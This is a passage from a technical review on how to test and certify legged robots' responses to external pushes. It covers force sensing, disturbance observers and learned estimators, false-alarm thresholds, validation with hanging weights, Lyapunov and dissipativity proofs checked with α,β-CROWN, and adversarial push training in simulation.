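| Wrist or foot force sensor | Force and torque passing through the wrist or ankle | About 1,000 Hz; 1–2% of full range | Power supply and clock |
| Tactile skin | Pressure and its location | Tens to hundreds of Hz; good location, rough force | Power supply and clock |
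| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rotation rate of one body | Hundreds of Hz; noisy during footfalls | The sensor itself, usually an input to both |
| Force plate | Total force on the floor | 1,000 Hz or more; about 1% | Nothing on the robot |
| Motion capture | Positions of markers | 100 Hz or more; less than a millimetre | Nothing, until a mass model converts motion into force |

Borremans and colleagues measured the motor-current error on a single-joint rig. The joint-torque error comes from *FACTR 2* (2026), a paper on force sensing for low-cost arms, and was measured on a Franka, a research arm with torque sensors in its joints. While the Franka moved freely, its external torque readings averaged 0.45 newton-metres per joint, although the true value was zero.

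A joint torque sensor sits after the gearbox, so gearbox friction and a wrong motor constant don't affect its reading. But it measures the total load on the link, and software still has to subtract gravity and inertia, so an unmodelled payload can still be mistaken for a push. Shan and Pham (2023), in *Sensorless Estimation of Contact Using Deep-Learning for Human-Robot Interaction*, call external torque sensors reliable but expensive and vulnerable to impacts. That vulnerability is a drawback in push tests.

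A wrist or foot sensor needs a mass model only for the parts beyond it, but it misses forces applied elsewhere. A wrist sensor, for example, doesn't detect a push on the elbow. *UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024) describes the same limit in a common method that calculates joint torques from such sensors. The foot forces that Han and colleagues reconstruct from joint data can't replace a foot sensor, because they share the joint data's errors.

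A sensor is a less independent check once the controller uses its readings. Schperberg, Wang and Di Cairano (2026), in *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control*, mounted a six-axis force sensor on the wrist of an arm carried by a Go2, a four-legged robot. A learned policy controls the robot's legs. Their controller converts the measured force into a hand velocity, so that the robot yields to a person's push. If the sensor drifted, it would both move the robot and make the recorded force of the push wrong.

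Tactile skin shows directly where a contact is, which often can't be determined from joint loads. But *FACTR 2* notes that soft capacitive and magnetic sensors are not designed for the larger forces at the end of an arm. *MOB-Net* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds that extra sensors increase a robot's cost, inertia and chance of failure.

Force plates can detect an external force that does not appear in the residual's base entries. When someone pulls a standing robot backwards with 60 newtons, the plates measure the 60 newtons of friction that hold it in place, without needing a model of its joints. If the robot is moving, calculating the external force also requires the acceleration of its centre of mass. Cameras can supply this, but not accurately over short intervals. With 0.1 millimetres of random noise in each position, three positions a hundredth of a second apart give an acceleration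 error of about 2.4 metres per second squared, or 86 newtons for a 35-kilogram robot. Positions a tenth of a second apart reduce the error to less than 1 newton but blur any shorter push.

A sensor signal that does not depend on the simulator can still be a poor detector of external forces. In *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* (DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang, 2023), four people tugged a walking four-legged robot to the left and then to the right. A learned force estimator identified both tugs in all ten of an expert's trials, while the raw accelerometer signal did so in two. In 30 trials by beginners, the estimator succeeded in 70% and the accelerometer signal in 13%. The estimator was more accurate because it combined accelerometer and joint data, but a fault in either source would affect its estimates.

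### Estimators trained in the policy's simulator

In *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a force estimator and a walking policy together for the Go1, another small four-legged robot. The estimator network receives the last ten sets of joint angles, joint speeds, body rotation rates, gravity directions, commands and actions, which cover 0.18 seconds. It outputs the force on the body in newtons, and the simulator supplies the correct force during training.

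The estimator receives no torque measurement, so it has to infer a load from signs such as how far a joint sags from its target. The load it infers from a given sag depends on the simulated motors. At the real robot's stiffness of 30 newton-metres per radian, a load of 6 newton-metres bends a joint by 0.2 radians if its target stays fixed. If the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque, the joint bends by 0.25 radians, which in the simulator would correspond to a load of 7.5 newton-metres. The policy learned with the same simulated motors, so its response can be wrong for the same reason.

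Joint training links the two networks further, because the training signal that improves the policy also passes through the estimator's outputs and can shift the force estimate towards whatever helps the robot walk. A push outside the training range also produces motions that are new to both networks, so the estimator is least reliable as a check when the policy most needs checking.

In simulation, the typical error was 1.4 to 2.8 newtons for sustained forces of up to 50 newtons. On the real robot, Wang and colleagues used references that share nothing with the simulator, a 5-kilogram dumbbell and a spring scale:

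| Load on the standing robot | Reference | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell on the back | 49 N | 45.9 N | 6.3% |
| Pull along the body | 41 N | 39.7 N | 3.2% |
| Pull to the side | 45 N | 50.1 N | 11.3% |

The estimate took about a second to settle after the dumbbell was added or removed. These are single readings from a standing robot, so they don't show how accurate the estimate is while it walks. Errors in the estimate also affect control, because the robot follows a leash by converting the estimated pull into a speed. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently strong forward pull, an error of 2 newtons changes the commanded speed by at most 0.1 metres per second. At the same gain, the sideways error of 5.1 newtons would change it by about 0.26 metres per second.

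The estimator of DeFazio and colleagues is even less directly connected to real forces. Its training labels were sudden changes in the simulated robot's velocity. On hardware, they could check only the direction of a tug because they had no true values for its size.

Developers can measure part of the simulator's error directly. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares the force under one foot in simulation and on hardware while a learned policy pitches the body up and down. Close agreement would be evidence that an estimator trained in the simulator works for that motion, but not that it works during a hard shove.

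An observer can pass on its errors, just as a simulator can. In the simulation study *Neural Network Learning of Robot Dynamic Uncertainties and Observer-based External Disturbance Estimation*, Li, Badre and colleagues trained a network to reproduce an observer's output when no external force acted. They subtracted the network's prediction from the observer's output to isolate the external force. This cancels any constant observer error. But if the observer captured only 90% of every disturbance, the isolated force would also be 10% too small, and comparing the observer with the network would not reveal this error.

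### Analytic observers and learned corrections

An analytic observer's errors are easier to trace than a learned estimator's, because each follows from a term in a known equation. A learned estimator can include effects that the equation omits, such as friction that depends on a joint's recent motion. Both MOB-Net and NEXT (the estimator in *FACTR 2*) learn from real-robot data, so a simulator's errors can't carry over into both the controller and the estimator.

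MOB-Net keeps the momentum observer and learns its errors. Lim and colleagues built it for TOCABI, a humanoid robot weighing about 100 kilograms. Six recurrent networks cover the two arms, two legs, waist and base. Each predicts the observer's error and its standard deviation, and the software subtracts the predicted error from the residual.

The training labels for the upper body come from motion without contact, when the entire residual is error. The legs always carry weight, so Lim and colleagues measured the ground forces with sensors in the feet and subtracted their effect from the residual. They recorded an hour of walking and an hour of upper-body motion. They report substantially smaller errors than with the observer alone, and better results on unfamiliar data than with a network that predicts the external torque directly. *Proprioceptive External Torque Learning for Floating Base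 Robot* (2023) tested an earlier version of that direct network on the real robot as it walked, and its estimates were closer to the foot-sensor measurements than those of a momentum observer with a friction model.

Training MOB-Net on foot sensor data makes it share the sensors' errors. If the sensors read 5% too low, its leg estimates will be about 5% too low as well, and testing against the same sensors won't show the error.

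NEXT needs no force sensor for training. An arm moves freely for ten minutes, and a recurrent network learns to predict the motor torque from half a second of joint angles, joint speeds and gaps between target and measured angles. In use, the external torque is the measured motor torque minus the prediction. *FACTR 2* reports these average errors per joint, in newton-metres, on a Franka and on a Piper, an arm that costs about $2,500:

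| Estimator | Franka, person pushing | Franka, free motion | Piper, free motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid-body model, direct subtraction | 4.40 | 2.46 | 0.44 |
| Momentum observer | 1.47 | 2.43 | 0.25 |
| NEXT | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The reference for the pushes was the Franka's built-in torque estimate, which was not used in training. The observer used a published mass model for the Franka and had no friction term, so a better model would probably narrow the gap. NEXT still depends on the motor's torque constant. If the constant is 10% too high, the measured torque, the prediction and their difference are also 10% too high. Free motion can't reveal this error because the true external torque is zero. *FACTR 2* acknowledges that correcting the scale requires an external force sensor.

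A learned correction can also subtract the push itself. Under PD control, a large gap between target and measured angle goes with a large motor torque. If a person holding the arm causes the gap, a network trained only on free motion can attribute the torque to the arm's own movement. When the developers of NEXT added this gap as an input to one type of recurrent network, the error in free motion fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 newton-metres, but the error during contact rose to about 1.5 or more. The type they chose had its lowest errors in both cases with the full half-second of history. Its error in free motion was 0.41 newton-metres, against 0.42 for the best version of the other type, but its error during contact was 0.55, against 1.94. Lim and colleagues addressed a similar problem by adding random torques of up to 50 newton-metres at the leg joints during data collection, because real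 collisions produce joint speeds and torques that ordinary walking doesn't.

The September 2026 system of Zeng and colleagues combines the two approaches on a wheeled-legged robot with an arm. It explains the residual r as the sum of the forces λ at the wheels and a wrench w at the hand:

r ≈ J_cᵀλ + J_eᵀw

where J_c and J_e are the Jacobians of the wheel contacts and the hand. With λ and w stacked in one vector x, and the two transposed Jacobians side by side in a matrix B, the software solves

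minimise ½‖W(r − Bx)‖² + ½xᵀRx, subject to Ax ≤ b

W weights the entries of the residual, R penalises large forces, and the inequality sets the physical limits at the wheels. A network then corrects the estimated hand force.

A comparison network of the same size predicted the hand force directly. With correct masses, its total error was 4.0 newtons, against 2.1 for the physical calculation alone and 1.7 for the calculation combined with a network's correction. With masses 20% too low or too high, the direct network and the physical calculation had similar errors, between 5.4 and 6.3 newtons, while the combination's error stayed at about 2. The correcting network was trained on simulated data, so its correction still depends on the same simulator as the policy.

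The hardware test was more independent because neither the estimator nor the policy received readings from the force sensor at the hand. While the robot wiped a board with a commanded force of 15 newtons, the estimate differed from the sensor reading by 2.7 newtons. A push on the trunk would be a harder test, since B covers only forces at the wheels and the hand. Part of the push would appear as a false force at the wheels or hand, and the rest would appear in the unexplained remainder r − Bx, which is therefore worth recording.

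### From a residual to an alarm

Raising the alarm threshold on a residual reduces false alarms but increases missed pushes and the detection delay.

The observer with a gain of 3 per second on a 35-kilogram body had noise with a standard deviation σ of about 5 newtons. At 50 Hz it produces 180,000 readings per hour. If the noise is Gaussian and each reading is independent of the others, a threshold T gives

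false alarms per hour = 180,000 × 2Q(T/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The delay in the table is the time until the average residual reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Delay for a steady 30 N pull | Missed shoves of 60 N for 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N (3σ) | 486 | 0.23 s | 1% |
| 20 N (4σ) | 11 | 0.37 s | 40% |
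| 25 N (5σ) | 0.1 | 0.60 s | 91% |

No threshold in the table works well for the short shove, because the shove raises the residual to an average peak of only 16 newtons. Requiring two successive readings above 15 newtons seems to help, since the calculated false alarm rate is then only about one per hour.

This calculation fails when the robot walks, because errors from footfalls follow the robot's steps instead of being random and independent. Suppose the robot takes two steps per second, and each step raises the residual to 15 newtons even when nobody touches the robot. Noise of only 10 newtons, or 2σ, then pushes the residual over the 25-newton threshold. The chance of this is 2.3% per step, which gives about 160 false alarms per hour instead of one every ten hours.

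Requiring two successive readings above the 15-newton threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If an unusually hard footfall raises the residual to 30 newtons, the residual takes 0.23 seconds to fall below the threshold, so about 11 successive readings exceed it.

The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured from recordings of undisturbed walking, counting all the alarms from one footfall as one event. If separate events are independent, three hours without an alarm mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per hour for the gaits and floors in the recording. A low percentage can still mean frequent alarms. DeFazio and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.4% for the expert's trials, which at two checks per second would mean more than 300 falsely detected tugs per hour.

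A threshold can also vary with the expected error. Lim and colleagues set theirs using MOB-Net's predicted standard deviation, and report more sensitive and consistent collision detection. *FACTR 2* uses two thresholds: a contact signal switches on at a high value and off only at a lower one. This prevents rapid switching but not the initial false alarm.

### Validating an observer with known forces

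A hanging weight applies a force that doesn't depend on the robot's motors or software. In HKUST's *Sensorless contact wrench estimation for industrial robots*, a cable and pulley applied loads of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 kilograms to an arm from several directions. A wrist load cell supplied both the training labels and the reference values, so a calibration error would affect both. The weights provide a separate check on the load cell.

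Torques injected through the robot's own motors, as in the test by Lyu and colleagues, can't replace weights. If a motor delivers less torque than commanded, the estimate can still match the injected command. For a legged robot, a suitable procedure is:

1. **Fix the software.** Record the versions of the policy, observer, mass model and filters, along with all gains and thresholds, and don't change them after the first trial.
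2. **Check the reference.** Hang weighed masses from a load cell that supplied no training data. Each kilogram should add 9.81 newtons.
3. **Load the standing robot.** Pull at marked points through a cable and pulley, in several directions and postures, with forces that span the disturbance set. Increase the load in steps and then reduce it, because friction can make the estimates differ on the way up and down.
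4. **Release the load suddenly.** This produces a rapid change of known size, from which to measure the delay.
5. **Repeat while the robot walks.** Apply the force at different points of the stride, in random order. Put the load cell at the robot's end of the cable, because an accelerating weight doesn't pull with a constant force.
6. **Record undisturbed walking.** Continue long enough to support the claimed false-alarm rate.
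7. **Introduce faults.** Change one assumed mass, motor constant or encoder offset at a time by a known amount, and record which signals move. If the observer and its check move together, they are not independent for that fault.

The results should give the offset, scale error, scatter and delay for each direction and contact point, since a single average can hide a large sideways error.

An outsider needs the raw data as well as the final estimates to repeat the check. The log should contain joint angles and speeds, inertial readings, motor currents, commanded torques, and the policy's inputs, outputs and memory. It should also contain the residual before and after filtering, every alarm, and the load cell's readings. All of these need time stamps and a shared synchronisation signal, because a clock error of 50 milliseconds would change the measured delay by 50 milliseconds. The log should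 also include the robot's weighed mass with its battery, the position and direction of each force, the floor, the calibration records and the exact software files.

The log has to include failed and discarded trials. DeFazio and colleagues ran 42 tugging trials but analysed 40, explaining that they excluded the other two because the robot fell over and data was not saved. Falls are the most important results of a push test, so an outsider needs to know what force acted before each fall and whether the alarm sounded.

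## Proving a bound on the controller's response

A proof covers every force in the disturbance set and every starting state in a stated region, including combinations that no tester would think to try in a push test. It usually establishes that the robot never leaves the region and that its response to the force stays within a stated limit. Both guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the robot, its motors and its policy.

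### Lyapunov functions and invariant regions

A region contains infinitely many starting states, so nobody can check the trajectory from each one. Proofs instead use a function V of the state that is zero at the state the robot should return to, such as standing upright, and positive everywhere else. If V decreases along every possible motion, it is a *Lyapunov function*, and the robot moves towards the target as if going steadily downhill. Checking that V decreases requires only its rate of change at each state, not the trajectory.

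Under an external force, V can't decrease everywhere, because a push moves even a robot that is already at the target. But if V decreases at every state where it equals some value ρ, whichever force in the disturbance set is acting, then the region where V is at most ρ is a *robust invariant set*, meaning that no trajectory starting in it can leave.

The body from the feedback example shows how this works. Let it have a mass of 35 kilograms and a damping of 70 newton-seconds per metre, and let an unknown force d of up to 60 newtons act on it in either direction:

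v̇ = −2v + d/35

With V = v², the rate of change is

V̇ = 2v·v̇ = −4v² + 2vd/35 ≤ −4|v| × (|v| − 0.86)

V therefore decreases whenever the speed is above 0.86 metres per second, so a body that starts below this speed never exceeds it. The proof assumes a limit on the size of the force but not on how fast it changes, so it also covers the ten-millisecond shove for which the observer's error bound was useless.

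For a robot with many state variables, the proof has to find the worst force at each state. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do this with a formula. If only the size of the disturbance is limited, the worst one pushes in the direction in which V rises fastest. The condition then contains only the state:

(rate of change of V without disturbance) + (steepest rise of V that the disturbance can cause) < 0

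They require this everywhere in the region except within a small distance μ of the target. The robot ends up near the target but may keep moving around it as long as the disturbance lasts.

### Storage functions and gain

An invariant region limits where the robot can go, but it gives the same limit for a light touch as for the strongest push. *Dissipativity* relates the response to the force. It uses a *storage function* V, which is zero at the target, never negative, and comparable to stored energy. If d is the disturbance and e the response of interest at each time step, the *dissipation inequality* is

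V(final state) − V(initial state) ≤ sum of s(d, e) over all steps

The function s, called the *supply rate*, limits how much the stored quantity can grow in one step. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, require this inequality together with invariance. They state both conditions for bounded sets of states and disturbances because their verification program can check only bounded sets.

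Different supply rates give different guarantees. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², the inequality rearranges to

sum of |e|² ≤ γ² × sum of |d|² + V(initial state)

because V can't end up negative. The number γ is a bound on the *ℓ2-gain*, the ratio between the overall size of the response and that of the disturbance. For the 35-kilogram body, the storage function ½v² proves a gain of 1/70 from force to speed. Under a steady 60 newtons, the long-run root-mean-square speed is therefore at most 60/70, or 0.86 metres per second. The body actually reaches this speed, so the bound is as tight as it can be.

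### Passivity and unknown objects

If e is the velocity at the point where the force acts, the supply rate s = d × e is the mechanical power flowing into the robot. A robot that satisfies the inequality with this supply rate is *passive*, meaning that its stored energy never grows by more than the work the external force does on it. The 35-kilogram body is passive because its kinetic energy changes at the rate dv − 70v², which never exceeds the supplied power dv.

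Passivity would be valuable when a robot touches something it has no model of. At the contact, the robot and the object move together and exert opposite forces, so any power that flows into one flows out of the other. If both are passive, their total stored energy can't increase, and the contact can't produce an oscillation that keeps growing. The proof doesn't require the object's mass or stiffness, so it applies to a table, a spring or a swinging door, but not to another motor or a person who pushes in time with the robot's movement.

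Passivity also does not limit the contact force. The 35-kilogram body has 17.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second. If it hits a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the force peaks at about 1,900 newtons.

A learned policy can easily break passivity. A PD loop with a fixed target is passive because it acts like a spring and a damper, but the policy keeps moving the target. If the spring term exerts 6 newton-metres on the elbow and the policy moves the target at 2 radians per second in the same direction, it adds energy at 12 watts. A robot has to add energy to walk or lift, so a realistic claim might cover only a hand at rest against an object, or limit the energy the policy may add during contact. Junnarkar and colleagues list passivity among the properties their method can express, but their experiments don't test it.

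### Checking the condition box by box

All these conditions are inequalities that have to hold at every point of a continuous region. Testing sample points can't prove them, because a violation may lie between two samples. *α,β-CROWN*, a program originally built to verify neural networks, can. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it for control problems:

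1. Write the condition as a single function F of the state and the disturbance that must be positive. F contains the policy, the robot's equations and V.
2. Choose a box, meaning a range for each variable, that contains the whole region and the whole disturbance set.
3. Calculate a lower bound on F that holds throughout the box. The program replaces each curved or bent operation with straight lines that lie above and below it, and combines these lines backwards from the output to the inputs.
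4. If the lower bound is positive, the box is finished. If not, split it in two and repeat for each half.

The proof is complete when no unfinished box remains. Until then, the program also searches for counterexamples, and finding one refutes the condition. If time runs out before either happens, the program returns "unknown", which doesn't mean the controller is unsafe.

A small example shows why both the lines and the splitting matter. Let F(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x for x between −1 and 1, where ReLU, a common function in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The true minimum of F is 0.3. Bounding each term separately gives 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is too low to show that F is positive, because ReLU(x) and −0.5x reach their minimums at different values of x. The line 0.5x is never above ReLU(x), so replacing ReLU(x) with 0.5x gives a valid lower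 bound, which is exactly 0.3 because the last term cancels. Splitting the box at zero also gives 0.3, since ReLU is a straight line on each half. The α in the program's name refers to the adjustable slopes of such lines, and the β refers to multipliers that let the bounds take account of splits inside the network.

The region where V is at most ρ is rarely a box. The condition therefore becomes "either V is above ρ, or the inequality holds", which the program can check over a surrounding box. For a bounded disturbance, Li and colleagues check that

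V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(current state) + ψ(disturbance)

If ψ never exceeds ν, the region V ≤ ρ is invariant whenever ρ is at least ν/κ. For example, if V shrinks by 10% per step (κ = 0.1) and the disturbance adds at most 0.05 (ν = 0.05), then from a state with V = 0.5, the next value of V is at most 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so the system stays in the region V ≤ 0.5. The check must also show that the next state stays inside the box.

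### A pendulum certified in two ways

In April 2026, Junnarkar and colleagues compared this approach with an older one on a simulated pendulum. A motor at the pivot has to balance a 150-gram mass on a half-metre rod. The motor can deliver at most 0.75 newton-metres, barely more than the 0.74 that gravity exerts when the rod is horizontal. The disturbance is an unknown torque of up to 0.075 newton-metres, equivalent to a force of 0.15 newtons at the tip, or a tenth of the pendulum's weight.

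The older approach uses *quadratic constraints* and *linear matrix inequalities*. It replaces each nonlinear part of the system with a quadratic inequality that the part satisfies. For example, the sine in the gravity term lies between zero and the angle for angles from 0 to 180°. The proof then reduces to finding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, a convex problem that standard software solves in seconds.

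However, the proof has to cover everything the sine inequality allows, including a gravity torque that keeps growing in proportion to the angle. Beyond 58°, this fictitious torque is more than the motor can hold, although the real gravity torque never is. Junnarkar and colleagues reduced the problem by trying many constraints that hold only over smaller ranges, but the certified region remained tiny. α,β-CROWN instead analyses the actual sine function.

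The controller is a recurrent network with eight nodes and two memory variables. Junnarkar and colleagues took the initial controller and a quadratic storage function from the matrix method. They then trained a more flexible storage function, first with the controller fixed and then together with it. They trained on random states and disturbances and on the worst violations a gradient search could find. When the search stopped finding violations, the software enlarged the region. After training, α,β-CROWN determined the largest region it could verify.

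The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and angular speed (radians times radians per second). The second experiment had no external torque, but the torque reaching the pendulum could differ from the motor command by up to 25%.

| Method | Area with external torque | Total time | Area with uncertain motor | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
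| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

An ellipse with an area of 12.5 could extend to 60° and 3.8 radians per second. One with the same proportions and an area of 0.16 would reach only 7° and 0.43 radians per second. Most of the improvement came from the verifier, since the area grew 51-fold before any training. Training the storage function and the controller added another 52%. Verification also took most of the computing time. Training took 6 of the 32 minutes spent on the largest region.

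For the final controller and storage function, the gradient search found violations once the region's area exceeded 13.1. A perfect verifier could therefore have enlarged the region by at most about 5%. A much larger region would require a different controller or storage function.

The areas make the guarantee look somewhat stronger than it is. Each is a projection of a four-dimensional region, and it includes a combination of angle and speed if at least one setting of the controller's two memory variables puts that combination inside the region. A pendulum at the same angle and speed may lie outside the region if the controller's memory holds other values. The experiments also treat the external torque and the uncertain motor separately, so neither region covers a push on a pendulum whose motor is weak.

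### What a gain of 100 permits

In the experiment with the external torque, Junnarkar and colleagues also proved a gain bound of γ = 100 from the torque to the response, which combines the pendulum's angle in radians and its speed in radians per second. If the torque stays at its limit of 0.075 newton-metres, the bound means that the long-run root-mean-square response is at most 100 × 0.075 = 7.5. A response of 7.5 made up entirely of angle would put the pendulum 430° from upright, more than a full turn.

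The bound is even weaker for short pushes. If the largest torque acts on a pendulum at rest for a tenth of a second (ten time steps), the bound allows the sum of the squared responses to reach 100² × 10 × 0.075² = 562.5. One time step could account for the whole sum, so the bound allows a momentary response of almost 24.

The invariant region limits the response much more tightly. In the ellipse that extends to 60° and 3.8 radians per second, the response is at most 3.8 at every instant, not just on average. A region with an area of 12.5 would have to be very elongated to contain a response of 7.5.

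The gain bound is informative for weak disturbances, because the permitted response shrinks with them. It also implies that V decreases once the disturbance stops, so the pendulum returns towards upright, at least until it enters a tiny neighbourhood that the verifier excludes. But guaranteeing a long-run lean of at most 5° under the largest torque would require a γ of about 1.2. A smaller γ makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so the certified region would probably shrink. Junnarkar and colleagues fixed γ and maximised the region's area, so their results don't show how much smaller the region would be with a useful gain bound.

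### Larger systems, smaller forces

Wei and colleagues proved robust invariance for larger systems in July 2026. They trained each controller together with its Lyapunov function V, using networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity to inputs. That limit also bounds the curvature of V, which gives tighter lower bounds on each box. The table shows how long one graphics card took to check that V decreases, the slowest part of the proof.

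| Simulated system | State variables | Largest disturbance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.02 N of friction on the cart | 13 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.006 N sideways | 8 min |
| Arm with three rotating joints and one sliding joint | 8 | 0.025 N vertically at the tip | 9.5 h |

The eight-state arm is an advance in dimension, although larger certified systems may exist, particularly for regions with simpler shapes. However, the forces on the drone and the arm are tiny. The drone weighs about 20 newtons and its disturbance is 0.03% of that, while the force on the arm equals the weight of 2.5 grams. The pendulum's disturbance is a tenth of its weight, which is much closer to a shove.

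The proven bound is also loose, and the controller seems to perform much better than the proof guarantees. For the arm, μ is 0.24, so the proof allows even the final error at a joint to be at least 0.24 radians, or 14°. In 200 simulated runs with a slowly varying force, the combined error in positions and speeds fell below 0.05 after 5.6 seconds on average.

Going from four to six state variables multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. The systems differ in more than dimension, so these factors are only a rough guide. If each further pair of variables multiplied the time by 50, twelve variables would take nearly three years. Better bounds reduce the number of boxes, but in the worst case it still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, n. Wei and colleagues show that the worst-case number grows like (1/δ)ⁿ with the simplest bounds and like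 (1/δ)^(n/2) with bounds that use curvature, where δ is the required precision. For δ = 0.001 and n = 8, using curvature lowers the count from around 10²⁴ to around 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

Results for bigger systems are generally weaker. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains and verifies a controller for a ten-state drone in under ten minutes. It proves *contraction*, meaning that any two trajectories move closer together while they remain in a given region. A mathematical shortcut reduces the number of matrices in the final check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024. But the formulation doesn't include disturbances, and contraction alone doesn't show that the drone stays in the region.

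Full drone models, which usually have twelve states, remain difficult to verify. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) gives an estimated safe region for such a drone but no formal proof. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses the easier task of proving that a system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states over a fixed number of time steps. Its program solved ten of twelve benchmark problems, more than any of the five other tools tested. None of the six tools could certify the twelve-state drone over 50 steps. All six also failed on a four-state spacecraft docking problem, so the number of states isn't the only difficulty.

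*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) includes external forces on a drone along all three axes, but its controller receives the true forces as an input. On a real drone, an observer would have to estimate them, which would add lag and noise. The paper checks its safe region using a million random starting states, which can support a statistical claim but not a proof.

Most of these methods also adjust the controller until the proof succeeds, which an inspector who receives a finished policy can't do. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, leave the controller unchanged and search for an invariant region for it. They train an invertible network to distort the state space until the region becomes a box, which α,β-CROWN can check. This succeeded on all 45 test systems, while a method adapted from earlier work succeeded on none. But their definition of invariance doesn't include an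 external disturbance.

Finding a suitable V or region takes trial and error, but the final check doesn't depend on where the candidate came from. *LLM2Cert* (2026) therefore has language models propose certificates, which a logic solver or the proof checker Lean then verifies. Better proposals could eliminate much of the search, but checking them still gets harder as the dimension increases.

### Obstacles to a proof for a walking robot

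The G1's body alone has about 70 state variables, made up of 35 velocities and as many position coordinates. Halving each variable's range once produces 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, boxes. At a billion boxes per second, checking them would take more than 37,000 years. A good verifier splits only where it has to, but to finish in a reasonable time it would need to avoid almost all of these splits.

The policy's memory makes this worse. The pendulum's controller raised the number of variables from two to four, and the 40-step history that Han and colleagues use would add 4,680. The values in this history are closely related because they record a single motion, but a box lets them vary independently unless the proof includes the equations that connect them.

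Contact causes a different difficulty. Each foot can be in the air, sticking or sliding, which gives nine combinations for two feet even if each foot touches the ground at only one point. Each combination has its own equations, and an external force can change the order in which they occur. When a foot lands, the velocities can jump, so V must not increase across the jump by more than it falls during the rest of the step. Simulators usually find the contact forces by solving an optimisation problem at every time step. Li and colleagues list arithmetic, trigonometry and common network layers among the operations α,β-CROWN supports, but not such a solver.

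A walking robot also has no resting state to return to, so V has to be zero along the whole repeating gait. Someone has to find that gait for the trained policy before the proof can begin. Proofs about standing avoid this problem, but only if no push forces the robot to take a step.

Even a complete proof would apply only to a model of the system. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, note that many formal methods assume perfect models, which don't exist in practice. Junnarkar and colleagues, for instance, replace the pendulum's continuous motion with steps of 0.01 seconds, and their proof covers only those steps. Wei and colleagues use continuous time, but their controller responds instantly. The G1's policy holds each set of joint targets for 20 milliseconds.

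One remedy is to prove the result for many models at once. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) identifies a system from recorded motion and derives conditions that cover every model consistent with the noisy data. This works only if the true equations are a combination of functions chosen in advance, so the proof doesn't cover joint friction or a slipping foot if those functions leave them out.

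Another remedy is to count model error as part of the disturbance, but the proof then covers only smaller external forces. If the assumed mass of a 35-kilogram robot is wrong by 20%, an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared produces an error of 35 newtons. A proof for disturbances of up to 60 newtons in any direction would then cover pushes of only up to 25 newtons.

A disturbance observer can help check this allowance on the real robot, because its residual estimates the same lumped disturbance that the proof assumes is limited. If the residual exceeds the limit by more than the observer's own error, the robot is outside the conditions of the proof. A residual below the limit is weaker evidence that the conditions hold, since a slow observer can miss most of a short shove.

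## Finding the worst force and training against it

A developer can search the disturbance set for a force that makes the robot fall, although nobody can yet prove a bound for a complete walking robot. The search needs only a simulator, and the developer can then train the controller against the forces it finds.

### A network that learns to push

Random pushes rarely include a sequence that topples the robot. Suppose a force of fixed size can point in any of eight directions, chosen anew five times a second. Over 1.4 seconds, the direction is chosen seven times, which gives 8⁷, or about two million, possible sequences. If only one of them topples the robot, a thousand random trials have about a 0.05% chance of including it.

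In their 2024 attack on ANYmal, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of choosing forces at random. They trained an adversary network that receives the same observations as the walking policy and sets a new horizontal force on the robot's base each time the policy acts. The adversary loses one point for every time step in which the robot hasn't failed, so it scores highest by making the robot fall quickly. Smaller rewards for tilting the base, shaking it and overloading the motors guide the adversary before it has caused its first fall.

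With this reward alone, the adversary tended to flip its output between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a smoothness penalty, the product of the norms of the network's layers. This product is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, so two layers with norms of 2 and 3 amplify a change in the input at most sixfold. Keeping the product small makes the force change gradually with the robot's state. It also steers the search away from abrupt forces that the limit of 100 newtons per axis allows, so a policy that withstands a smooth adversary may still fail against an abrupt one.

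Retraining against the adversary helped only in the directions it had pushed. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues limited the adversary's sideways force to one direction, and the robot fell. They retrained the walking policy under these attacks, then trained a second adversary that could push to either side. The robot fell again, mainly because of forces in the direction that the first adversary could not use.

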